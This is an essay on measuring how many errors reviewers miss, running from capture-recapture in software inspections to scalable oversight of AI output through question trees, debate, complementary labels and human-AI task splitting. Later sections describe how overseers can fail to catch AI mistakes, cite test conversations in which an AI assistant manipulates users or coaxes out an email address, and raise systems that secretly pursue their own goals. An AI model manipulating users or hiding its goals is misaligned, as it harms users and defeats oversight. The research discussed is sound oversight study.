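Suppose the pump manufacturer plants ten errors in its design, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 real errors. If planted and real errors are equally easy to find, the reviewers have found 60% of each. That implies 12/0.6 = 20 real errors, of which eight remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this method to a 1972 proposal by Mills for software testing.

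Planting errors to test reviewers takes a fair amount of work, because someone who understands the design has to invent believable ones, keep a list of them, and make sure that none survives into the finished pump. Reviewers also spend time on invented problems. It is safer to plant the errors in a copy of finished work, as the *BMJ* did with published papers.

The main worry is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Musa and colleagues argued in 1984 that planted errors are much easier to find. If the pump's reviewers find 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 12 real errors they find are out of a total of 40, and 28 remain instead of the estimated eight.

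One remedy is to plant errors that people have actually made. In the NASA reading experiments, the researchers put such errors back into two kinds of documents. The errors in the general documents were ones the writers had made while drafting them. Those in NASA's own documents, which specified ground support software for satellites, had been found later in development. Errors planted this way are realistic, but they exclude any that nobody ever found, which are probably the hardest to detect.

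### Errors marked by experts

Another remedy is to ask experts to mark the errors in existing work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with planting errors. Its five datasets, built for research on scalable oversight, cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, Lojban (an invented language with a formal grammar) and some law.

| Dataset | Subject | Size | Where the errors came from |
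|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics and some applied subjects | 95 questions | A model altered correct solutions, and the researchers checked and revised the changes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | 191 questions | A model drafted misleading solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions | A model's own mistakes, on questions chosen because it mostly got them wrong |
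| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | A model inserted bugs, and the researchers kept those it later failed to notice |
| CELS | Lojban, surgery, law | 452 arguments | Models' own mistakes when arguing for opposite answers |

Recchia and colleagues asked five AI models, all since superseded, to judge whether each piece of reasoning was flawed and to identify the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but much worse at identifying the error. An experiment that counts every rejection of flawed work as a detected error will therefore overstate how many errors some reviewers find.

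People had the same difficulty. On the medical questions, a single clinician recognised 44% of the flawed answers as flawed, and described the same error as the reference clinician in only 34% of cases. Almost all the models did better than this, but on Lojban the human expert did far better than every model. The hardest task was finding the flaw in an argument that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Human experts matched the reference explanation for 26% of these arguments, compared with 60% of arguments that reached the wrong verdict.

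Marking errors takes experts a long time, and they often disagree. Two clinicians assessed every medical answer, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the official answer. In the surgery arguments, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, but only one objected to another 479. Recchia and colleagues left these disputed sentences out of the scoring. This avoids marking a model wrong because of a doubtful answer, but some of those sentences probably contain real errors that one doctor missed, in which case the scoring excludes some of the errors that are hardest to spot.

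These datasets also provide little evidence about flaws that span more than one part. Recchia and colleagues asked the experts on the science questions to give each flawed solution an unambiguous first error, and the reviewers of the CELS arguments marked individual sentences. The pump's double dose has no single location, because an expert could not say whether the mistake is on page 40 or page 130.

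The choice of planted errors can decide which method of review looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that division by part finds 60% of the errors that lie within one part and 5% of cross-part flaws, while repeat reading finds 50% and 40%. If none of the planted errors are cross-part flaws, division by part finds 60% of them and repeat reading finds 50%. If a third are cross-part flaws, repeat reading finds 47% of the total and division by part finds 42%. An experimenter can report the rates for the two kinds separately, and Fukui's contradictions between distant sections make this possible for one kind of flaw. But planting errors can't show how common each kind is in real work.

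### Comparing reviewers' lists

To estimate how many deer live in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. *Capture-recapture* applies this reasoning to errors by treating an error that two reviewers report as an animal caught twice.

Let *N* be the unknown total number of errors. One reviewer finds *n*₁ of them, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and every error is equally easy to find, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all errors:

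*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors, another finds 8, and 4 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's errors, so the second reviewer's 8 are probably about 40% of all the errors. That puts the total at about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so about 6 remain unfound.

This estimate takes little extra work, because reviewers write their lists anyway. But they have to write them before comparing notes, and someone has to remove the false alarms and decide when two reports describe the same error. If two of the first reviewer's unshared findings were false alarms, the estimated total would be 16 instead of 20. Small numbers also make the result unstable. If the reviewers shared three errors instead of four, about 12 would seem to remain unfound, and if they shared five, only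 three would.

The more serious problem is that some errors are easier to find than others, and reviewers don't all look for the same ones. The table shows the average result for each of three reviews of a design with 20 errors. Two reviewers work independently in each review, and each finds ten errors.

| Type of review | Shared errors | Different errors found | Errors estimated to remain | Errors that really remain |
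|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error has a 50% chance of being found | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten errors are easy (80%) and ten are hard (20%) | 6.8 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Each reviewer finds 80% of ten errors in their own area and 20% of ten in the other's | 3.2 | 16.8 | 14.5 | 3.2 |

When errors differ in difficulty, both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap a lot and the formula tends to underestimate how many errors are left. When reviewers have different assignments, their lists overlap less, and the formula tends to overestimate the number left.

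This estimate makes the review with separate assignments look the worst of the three, although it is the best. A manager who used capture-recapture to compare repeat reading with division by question could easily choose the wrong one. It would be better to put two reviewers on each assignment and make a separate estimate for each area, though differences in difficulty would still make those estimates too low. No version of the method can count an error that nobody had a chance to find, such as the double dose when each reviewer sees only one part of the pump design.

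### Tests on software inspections

At Lucent, Porter and colleagues needed a measure that was available soon after each inspection, because they had promised the developers they would drop any arrangement that worked badly. They tried capture-recapture and rejected it, partly because inspectors often found no defects in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. Instead, they used the number of defects found per thousand lines of code. This measure assumes that all the code is equally faulty, and they acknowledged that it was inaccurate.

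Two inspectors looking for the same things can still report entirely different defects. If a unit of code contains ten defects and each inspector independently finds 20% of them, their lists will have no defects in common about two-thirds of the time. *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates* (Walia and Carver, 2008) found that a document needs at least 10 to 23 defects for capture-recapture to be usable, depending on the formula. The Lucent inspections typically found fewer than four per unit, so the units may have been too small for this method.

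Briand and colleagues tested the method where they knew the true total, using lists of errors that NASA developers had found with their usual reading technique. They formed every possible group of two to six reviewers and compared six formulas, some of which allow for differences between errors or between reviewers. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four reviewers, no formula was satisfactory, and some occasionally gave totals several times too high. For larger groups, they recommended the *jackknife*, which allows errors to differ in difficulty. In its simplest form, with *k* reviewers, it takes the number of different errors found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one reviewer found. In the example with 10, 8 and 4, this gives 14 + 10/2, or 19.

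The jackknife did less well in some other studies. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), using data from 73 inspectors, favoured a different family of formulas. Thelin and Runeson found that the jackknife did worse than the alternatives in their data, and that estimates were no more accurate when the data fitted a formula's assumptions better. Averaging several formulas gave the most dependable results. A survey by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), reported that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field still needed practical experience with it.

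Some researchers tried to correct the bias directly. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam grouped errors by how many reviewers had found them and estimated each group separately. This helped, but the total was still too low when the cutoff between groups was 40% of reviewers. Others ranked the errors from most to least often found, fitted a falling curve, and extended it to estimate how many errors nobody found. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) proposed a rule for choosing between this method and capture-recapture, and the rule avoided extreme estimates in their data. In *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, Padberg (2002) compared the two methods on 16 of the NASA inspections. Capture-recapture was wrong by 24% on average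 and the curve by 36%.

Most of these tests used documents with a known set of errors. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) instead used requirements documents that students had written for real projects, containing the students' own mistakes. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but Walia and Carver still considered them useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

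A biased estimate can be good enough for deciding whether to stop reviewing. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of an organisation that wants to find at least 57% of the defects in each document. Reviewers find 20 of 30 defects, and the formula estimates a total of only 24. The organisation is right to stop, because the estimated detection rate of 83% and the true rate of 67% are both above the target. If the reviewers had found only 15 defects, the same estimate of 24 would give a rate of 63%, and the organisation would stop too early, because the true rate would be 50%.

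El-Emam and Laitenberger also simulated thousands of inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one scenario, two equally skilled reviewers each had a 45% chance of finding each easy defect and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. The basic formula's estimate was typically 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 33% too low when a third were hard, and 60% too low when two-thirds were hard. When all were hard, the reviewers shared no findings in 924 of 1,000 simulated inspections, so the formula gave no estimate for those.

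For two reviewers, El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by Chapman that always gives an answer:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

If two reviewers find 10 and 8 errors and share none, Chapman's formula estimates a total of 98. This is a poor guide to the actual number, but it is a good reason to inspect the work again. Decisions based on the formula were generally better than never reinspecting, although that is a low standard. Asking the reviewers what share of the errors they think they found takes even less effort. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero, so they were not consistently too high or too low, though individual guesses could be far off.

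### Tracing errors that surface later

An organisation can also record the faults that appear in testing and use, and check whether each one came from an error in the version that reviewers saw. If it did and nobody reported the error, the review missed it. Suppose reviewers of the pump find 14 errors, and testing and the first year of use expose four that they missed. The measured detection rate is 14/18, or 78%. If two further errors are never found, the true rate is 70%.

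The measured share of errors that reviewers caught is therefore usually too high, and it falls as more errors surface. It also depends on how heavily people use the product. More errors will surface in a pump with 100,000 users than in one with 500, so the first pump's reviewers will look worse even if they did equally good work. A fair comparison needs similar products, similar testing and the same length of follow-up.

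Porter and colleagues judged tracing to be the most accurate measure available, but its results would arrive long after the project had finished. They also expected trouble telling mistakes in the original work from those introduced by later changes. Tracing also requires someone to keep the reviewed versions and investigate each fault, which takes much more effort than comparing two lists.

Tracing can reveal errors that no reviewer was in a position to see. A bench test will expose the double dose even if nobody read both pages. The investigator should record both pages as the source, because recording only one would make a flaw that spans two parts look like an ordinary mistake.

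Traced errors can also improve estimates for later reviews. Padberg proposed comparing each new inspection with past ones whose true number of errors is known. For each possible total, the method calculates what share of the errors the group would have found and how much the reviewers would have differed. It then picks the total that makes these results most typical of past inspections. On eight of the NASA inspections, its estimates were off by 7% on average, compared with 22% for capture-recapture. But those eight inspections covered only two documents, so each estimate drew on other inspections of the same document. The method may do much worse on a new document.

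Even a small collection of traced errors is useful for planting. The pump manufacturer can put the errors its reviewers once missed into copies of similar designs and test a new way of dividing the review on realistic mistakes, including flaws that involve more than one part.

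## Dividing the review of AI output

Planted errors, overlapping lists and traced faults are useful only if someone can recognise a real error once another person points it out. Such a person may be hard to find for AI output. When an AI system writes a proof or a design that no single expert can follow, an organisation has to divide the judgement into pieces small enough for a person, or a weaker model that people have reason to trust, to assess. Researchers have proposed breaking the review into a tree of small questions, using debate to narrow it to one disputed point, and asking specialists only to rule out answers in their own fields.

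### A tree of small questions

*Factored cognition* means breaking a piece of reasoning into many small tasks that people can do without knowing the whole. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the example of someone who knows no theoretical physics and has 15 minutes to answer a hard physics question. This person will fail alone, but may get further with 100 assistants who each spend 15 minutes on one part. If every assistant has 100 more assistants, over 10,000 people are working on the question. Adding assistants in this way is called *amplification*. In *iterated amplification*, developers train a model to imitate what the whole group produces, then use that model as the assistant in the next round.

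Suppose that an AI system designs the insulin pump and writes a long argument that a patient who asks for 4 units will receive 4. The person at the top of the tree might split this into three questions:

- Does the software request the right number of motor steps, given the amount it assumes for each step?
- Does the motor make every step that the software requests?
- Does each step deliver the amount that the software assumes?

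Whoever gets the last question splits it again, between two assistants. One looks up the software's assumption on page 130 and reports 0.05 units. The other looks up the motor on page 40 and reports 0.1. The figures differ, so the answer is no and the argument fails, and nobody had to read more than a page to find this out.

The tree catches the double dose only because someone thought to ask whether the two amounts match. Without that question, the other two questions would both get a correct "yes" and the pump would pass.

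Large trees also need very reliable workers. If each question splits into four, and this happens four times, the tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 questions. Suppose the argument passes only if every answer is favourable, and each worker wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps. A sound argument would pass only about 3% of the time (0.99^341). Several people could answer each question to reduce such mistakes, but that multiplies the work.

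It is still unclear whether small tasks done without context can add up to expert judgement. *AGISF Week 4* describes an OpenAI project in which a model summarised a book page by page, then summarised the summaries. Most of the results were good, but this approach can miss the overall plot. It also mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs, even though grandmasters helped to coordinate them. The game shows that greater numbers don't always make up for less skill, although choosing chess moves as a team is different from answering a tree of questions.

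### Narrowing a dispute to one point

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a method of oversight. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In a simple version, one system defends an answer and the other attacks it.

For the pump, the defender might claim that the software requests the right number of steps, that the motor makes all of them, and that each step delivers the assumed amount. The critic disputes only the last claim. The defender cites the 0.05 units on page 130, the critic cites the 0.1 units on page 40, and the judge compares the two lines. In the tree of 341 questions, a debate would follow one branch from top to bottom, so the judge would consider at most five claims. With the same 1% rate of wrong rejections, the judge would accept a sound argument about 95% of the time.

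Advocates of debate argue that it should favour honesty. If the argument is sound, the defender can support any claim the critic picks with further true claims, until they reach one the judge can check directly. If the conclusion is false, some supporting claim must be false or missing, and the critic can trace the fault to a point the judge can check.

This depends on the critic finding the fault. A critic might be sure that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which of several hundred steps fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a newer form of debate that theorists designed to reduce the related risk of persuasive arguments that are hard for a judge to evaluate.

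### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can judge the whole argument. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then argued for it with a few subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

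Participants never saw the review. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it. Others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step seemed valid.

Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the best rule rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. That rule took almost the lowest estimate given for each step, so one very sceptical judge could in effect get an argument rejected. Ought chose it after seeing the data, and the results changed a lot under other rules. A less sceptical rule accepted nine of the false claims and still rejected 12 true ones. Two-level arguments were not clearly better than one-level arguments either, so the experiment doesn't show that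 a deeper tree helps.

According to Ought, judges overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence in eight of those nine accepted claims. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The rest of the film review suggested that they were adults (one was a college graduate), but these hints were scattered, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters of text.

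Another argument was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of its politics. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated what the argument had left out.

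True claims were rejected partly because some evidence is hard to divide. For example, a critic can praise a film through a paragraph of description without stating in any one sentence that it is good. The experts' mistakes in building the arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections, so better preparation would have helped.

The method had trouble even though the conditions were fairly favourable. The texts were short, and Ought's staff wrote the claims to suit two-level arguments. Many participants also judged several steps of the same argument, which gave them context they were not supposed to have.

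### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which stronger models argued before weaker models acting as judges. A model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge saw arguments only from the model that gave the answer.

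Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. Judges received a score of up to 100 points, the average of how well they identified correct answers and how well they identified wrong ones. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in those three pairs, although in one of them the gain fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

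Where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was without help, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Neither was true where debate failed. In one of the failed pairs, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined from consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates, where it had started to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Because the experiment had only five pairs and both conditions failed together, it can't show which matters more.

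Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds changed few verdicts and did not improve the score. On the programming problems, a second independent advocate for the answer did not help as much as a critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain there.

These results support having an independent critic more than they support using debate to divide a long argument. The judge could read the whole problem and answer, so nobody needed to narrow down what to review. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier experiments found clearer gains when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see, and smaller or no gains when the judge could see everything. Neither kind of experiment shows whether successive rounds can lead a judge to the one bad step in an argument too long to read.

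### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements, which they call *complementary labels*.

Suppose an AI system answers 400 medical questions, each with four possible answers, each from a different specialty. For each question, the organiser picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. The specialist says yes about 100 times, which identifies the correct answer, and rules out one option the other 300 times.

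Suppose the AI system chose the ruled-out option on 20 of those 300 questions. Those 20 answers are certainly wrong. The specialist ruled out one of the three wrong options at random on each question, so the specialist should have ruled out the system's choice in a third of its errors. The 20 known errors therefore imply about 60 errors in total, or an accuracy of about 80%.

In general, with *K* options, if *q* is the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

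*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Here *q* is 280/300, so *A* = 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80. The estimate is right on average but less precise than one based on the same number of full answers. To get the same precision, an organiser needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many complementary labels as full answers. That ratio is 3.5 in this example, but 71 with 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time.

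In a test on medical abstracts, complementary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers and 69.7% from the two combined. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, where it gave 10.8% instead of 19.4%, with a typical error of about 16 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining models, and the combinations it found beat hand-designed systems on three sets of questions.

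Yin and colleagues generated the labels in these tests from answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the labels were never mistaken. Specialists would sometimes be wrong, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. If specialists in the medical example wrongly rejected the correct answer 5% of the time, the estimate would fall from 80% to about 76%.

The method also measures a system's average accuracy over many questions, so it leaves most individual errors unidentified. Faults that lie between fields are also difficult to handle. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers looking for a bug could each confirm that it does not come from their own component. With the pump's double dose, the mechanical engineer and the programmer could both honestly say this.

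### Sharing a task between people and a model

In the schemes described so far, a person could decide how to split the work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a model, GPT-5-mini, to split it instead. The model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, and could correct its answers to the others. The model then combined the results into a final answer.

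The researchers tried this on the questions where the model was least sure of its overall answer. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that needed a web search, by 25 on questions about long texts, and by 18 on a set of very hard academic questions. It fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on three sets of questions about detecting deception.

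These figures each come from about 30 questions or fewer, so their exact values are not very reliable. On the 122 questions kept for the final test, people were right about 26% of the time with delegation and 28% without it, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The failure on deception has a clear explanation, however. In some of these tasks, people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice, and none about whether the assistant was trying to manipulate the user. People could therefore answer every subtask correctly without considering manipulation.

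Sending people the subtasks on which the model had low confidence would not have solved this either, because on the deception tasks the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In one set of conversations, groups of people were about as accurate as the model but made different mistakes. People noticed an assistant trying to coax out an email address, while the model detected suspicious links. Dividing the review by question, with people checking for manipulation and the model for technical threats, might have used both strengths.

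*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from an overlapping team, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Groups were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% of the time when Google's Gemini split the task and suggested answers to parts of it.

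Despite that small improvement, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone. The table converts the published percentages into counts for 1,000 typical questions.

| | Gemini right (634 questions) | Gemini wrong (366 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups right without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| Groups right with delegation | 565 | 80 | 645 |

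With delegation, people gave the right answer more often when Gemini already had it, but less often when Gemini was wrong and they could have corrected it. An organisation that relies on people to catch the model's mistakes would lose 52 of 132 corrections, even though its measured accuracy would rise. Groups also became worse at recognising detailed but unsafe plans for an AI agent (from 89.7% to 84.9%).

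One reason may be that people had little left to do. On the largest set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly looked over its answers. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they assigned people to the two conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. But Xu and colleagues found a related pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right but only 5 points when it was wrong, and the 5-point rise could be chance.

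Combining separate answers from people and Gemini could in principle do much better, reaching 76.6% accuracy if someone could always tell which of the two to believe. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between people and models, mostly based on how confident each was, but on average these did slightly worse than relying on the better of the two. They suggest collecting people's judgements before showing them any advice, and point to an earlier study in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

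### Findings that share an assumption

Each task so far has had an answer that someone could look up, but the hardest judgements about AI may not have one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI systems do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe to use. The paper, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of the AI systems is trying to deceive anyone.

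Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a judgement can leave smaller questions that are still hard to answer. For example, to decide whether a new system might secretly pursue goals of its own, reviewers might ask how much they can learn about it from an experiment on a smaller model. Experts may still disagree about this smaller question, and their judgements may be wrong in the same direction. Most oversight schemes assume that a person can answer the smallest questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true for safety research.

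They also describe a problem with combining the answers. Ten research papers might each give some evidence that a new system is safe. If the papers are independent, together they are strong evidence. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a safe system always passes a certain kind of test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. Someone who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely sees ten passes in a row. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe is now

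0.5^10 / (1 + 0.5^10),

or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case even an unsafe system would pass every time. An unsafe system would then pass all ten with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The chance that the system is unsafe becomes 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, which is roughly 90 times higher. Another hundred tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the theory.

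Trees of questions and debates both handle this poorly. They work best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, so that one false part is enough to undermine it. Here each paper could be correct on its own, and a critic who examined them one at a time might find nothing to dispute. The mistake is treating them as ten separate reasons. Human institutions make similar mistakes. Boeing's hazard assessment agreed with the industry guidelines, but both relied on the same wrong assumption about pilots.

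Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share their training and can produce far more papers than people can compare. Reviewers could read only a few key papers, but would then depend on whoever chose the papers. Among other remedies, they suggest using methods from engineering safety cases to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and asking AI systems to condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. They are making an argument about future research and did not measure how often such mistakes occur. But the arithmetic applies to any assessment that adds up related findings, which is a reason to test the shared theory before commissioning another paper.

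### How far human review is a guide

One of the main reasons that institutions divide review work is the cost of human reviewers, and AI reviewers remove that reason. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 cost under $1 per paper. If a manufacturer split a pump design into ten parts and assigned one reviewer to each pair of parts, it would need 45 reviewers. That is impractical with people but may be affordable with a model. Grant agencies can barely afford to have three people read the same proposal, but they could have a model read it a hundred times.

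However, copies of one model are not independent reviewers. If the model never notices a fifth of the errors in a design, any number of copies will find at most 80% of them. Different models can also make many of the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how closely mistakes coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical mistakes. They found 0.60 for Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.41 for pairs of a model and a group of people. *ART* (2026), which proposes a system for checking claims, warns that a judge from the same model family as the author may inherit the author's biases.

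The natural response is to use a mix of reviewers, as human institutions already try to do. Litvak's pooled results suggest this can work with AI systems. Adding people should help further, as long as they form their own views before seeing the models' answers. But a mixed group can still miss the same problems, as Litvak's systems did with some omissions.

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, which rewards work that looks correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after such training will tend to be the ones people don't notice. By contrast, the *BMJ*'s planted errors, and most of those in software experiments, did not come from any effort to satisfy reviewers. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, suppose training removed all the easy ones. The work would be better and the three reviewers just as skilled, yet their detection rate would fall from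 55% to 22%. A rate measured on human work could therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in AI work.

Human authors also write to please reviewers, and grant applicants do so with great care, so the difference with AI is partly one of degree. The tendency to write for approval is a good reason to rely on checks that don't depend on anyone's impression. A bench test of an insulin pump measures how much insulin comes out, however persuasive the design document is. The problem is worst for questions with no such test, including many in a safety assessment.

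Finally, a model may decide how to split the review. In an active design review, a human organiser writes the questions. When GPT-5-mini took over that role, it wrote questions about gardening. A person can guard against this by reading the list of questions, which is much shorter than the work, and asking whether the conclusion could still be false if every answer were favourable. For the pump, this check should reveal the missing question about the size of each motor step.

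But this check can also fail. Some of Ought's participants did almost exactly this task, judging a main claim while assuming its subclaims were true, and they still accepted the argument about the Chinese film. Ought proposed letting the opposing expert make claims as well as quote. The expert could then have written that nothing in the argument showed why the reviewer was glad, which would have given the judges a specific gap to look for.
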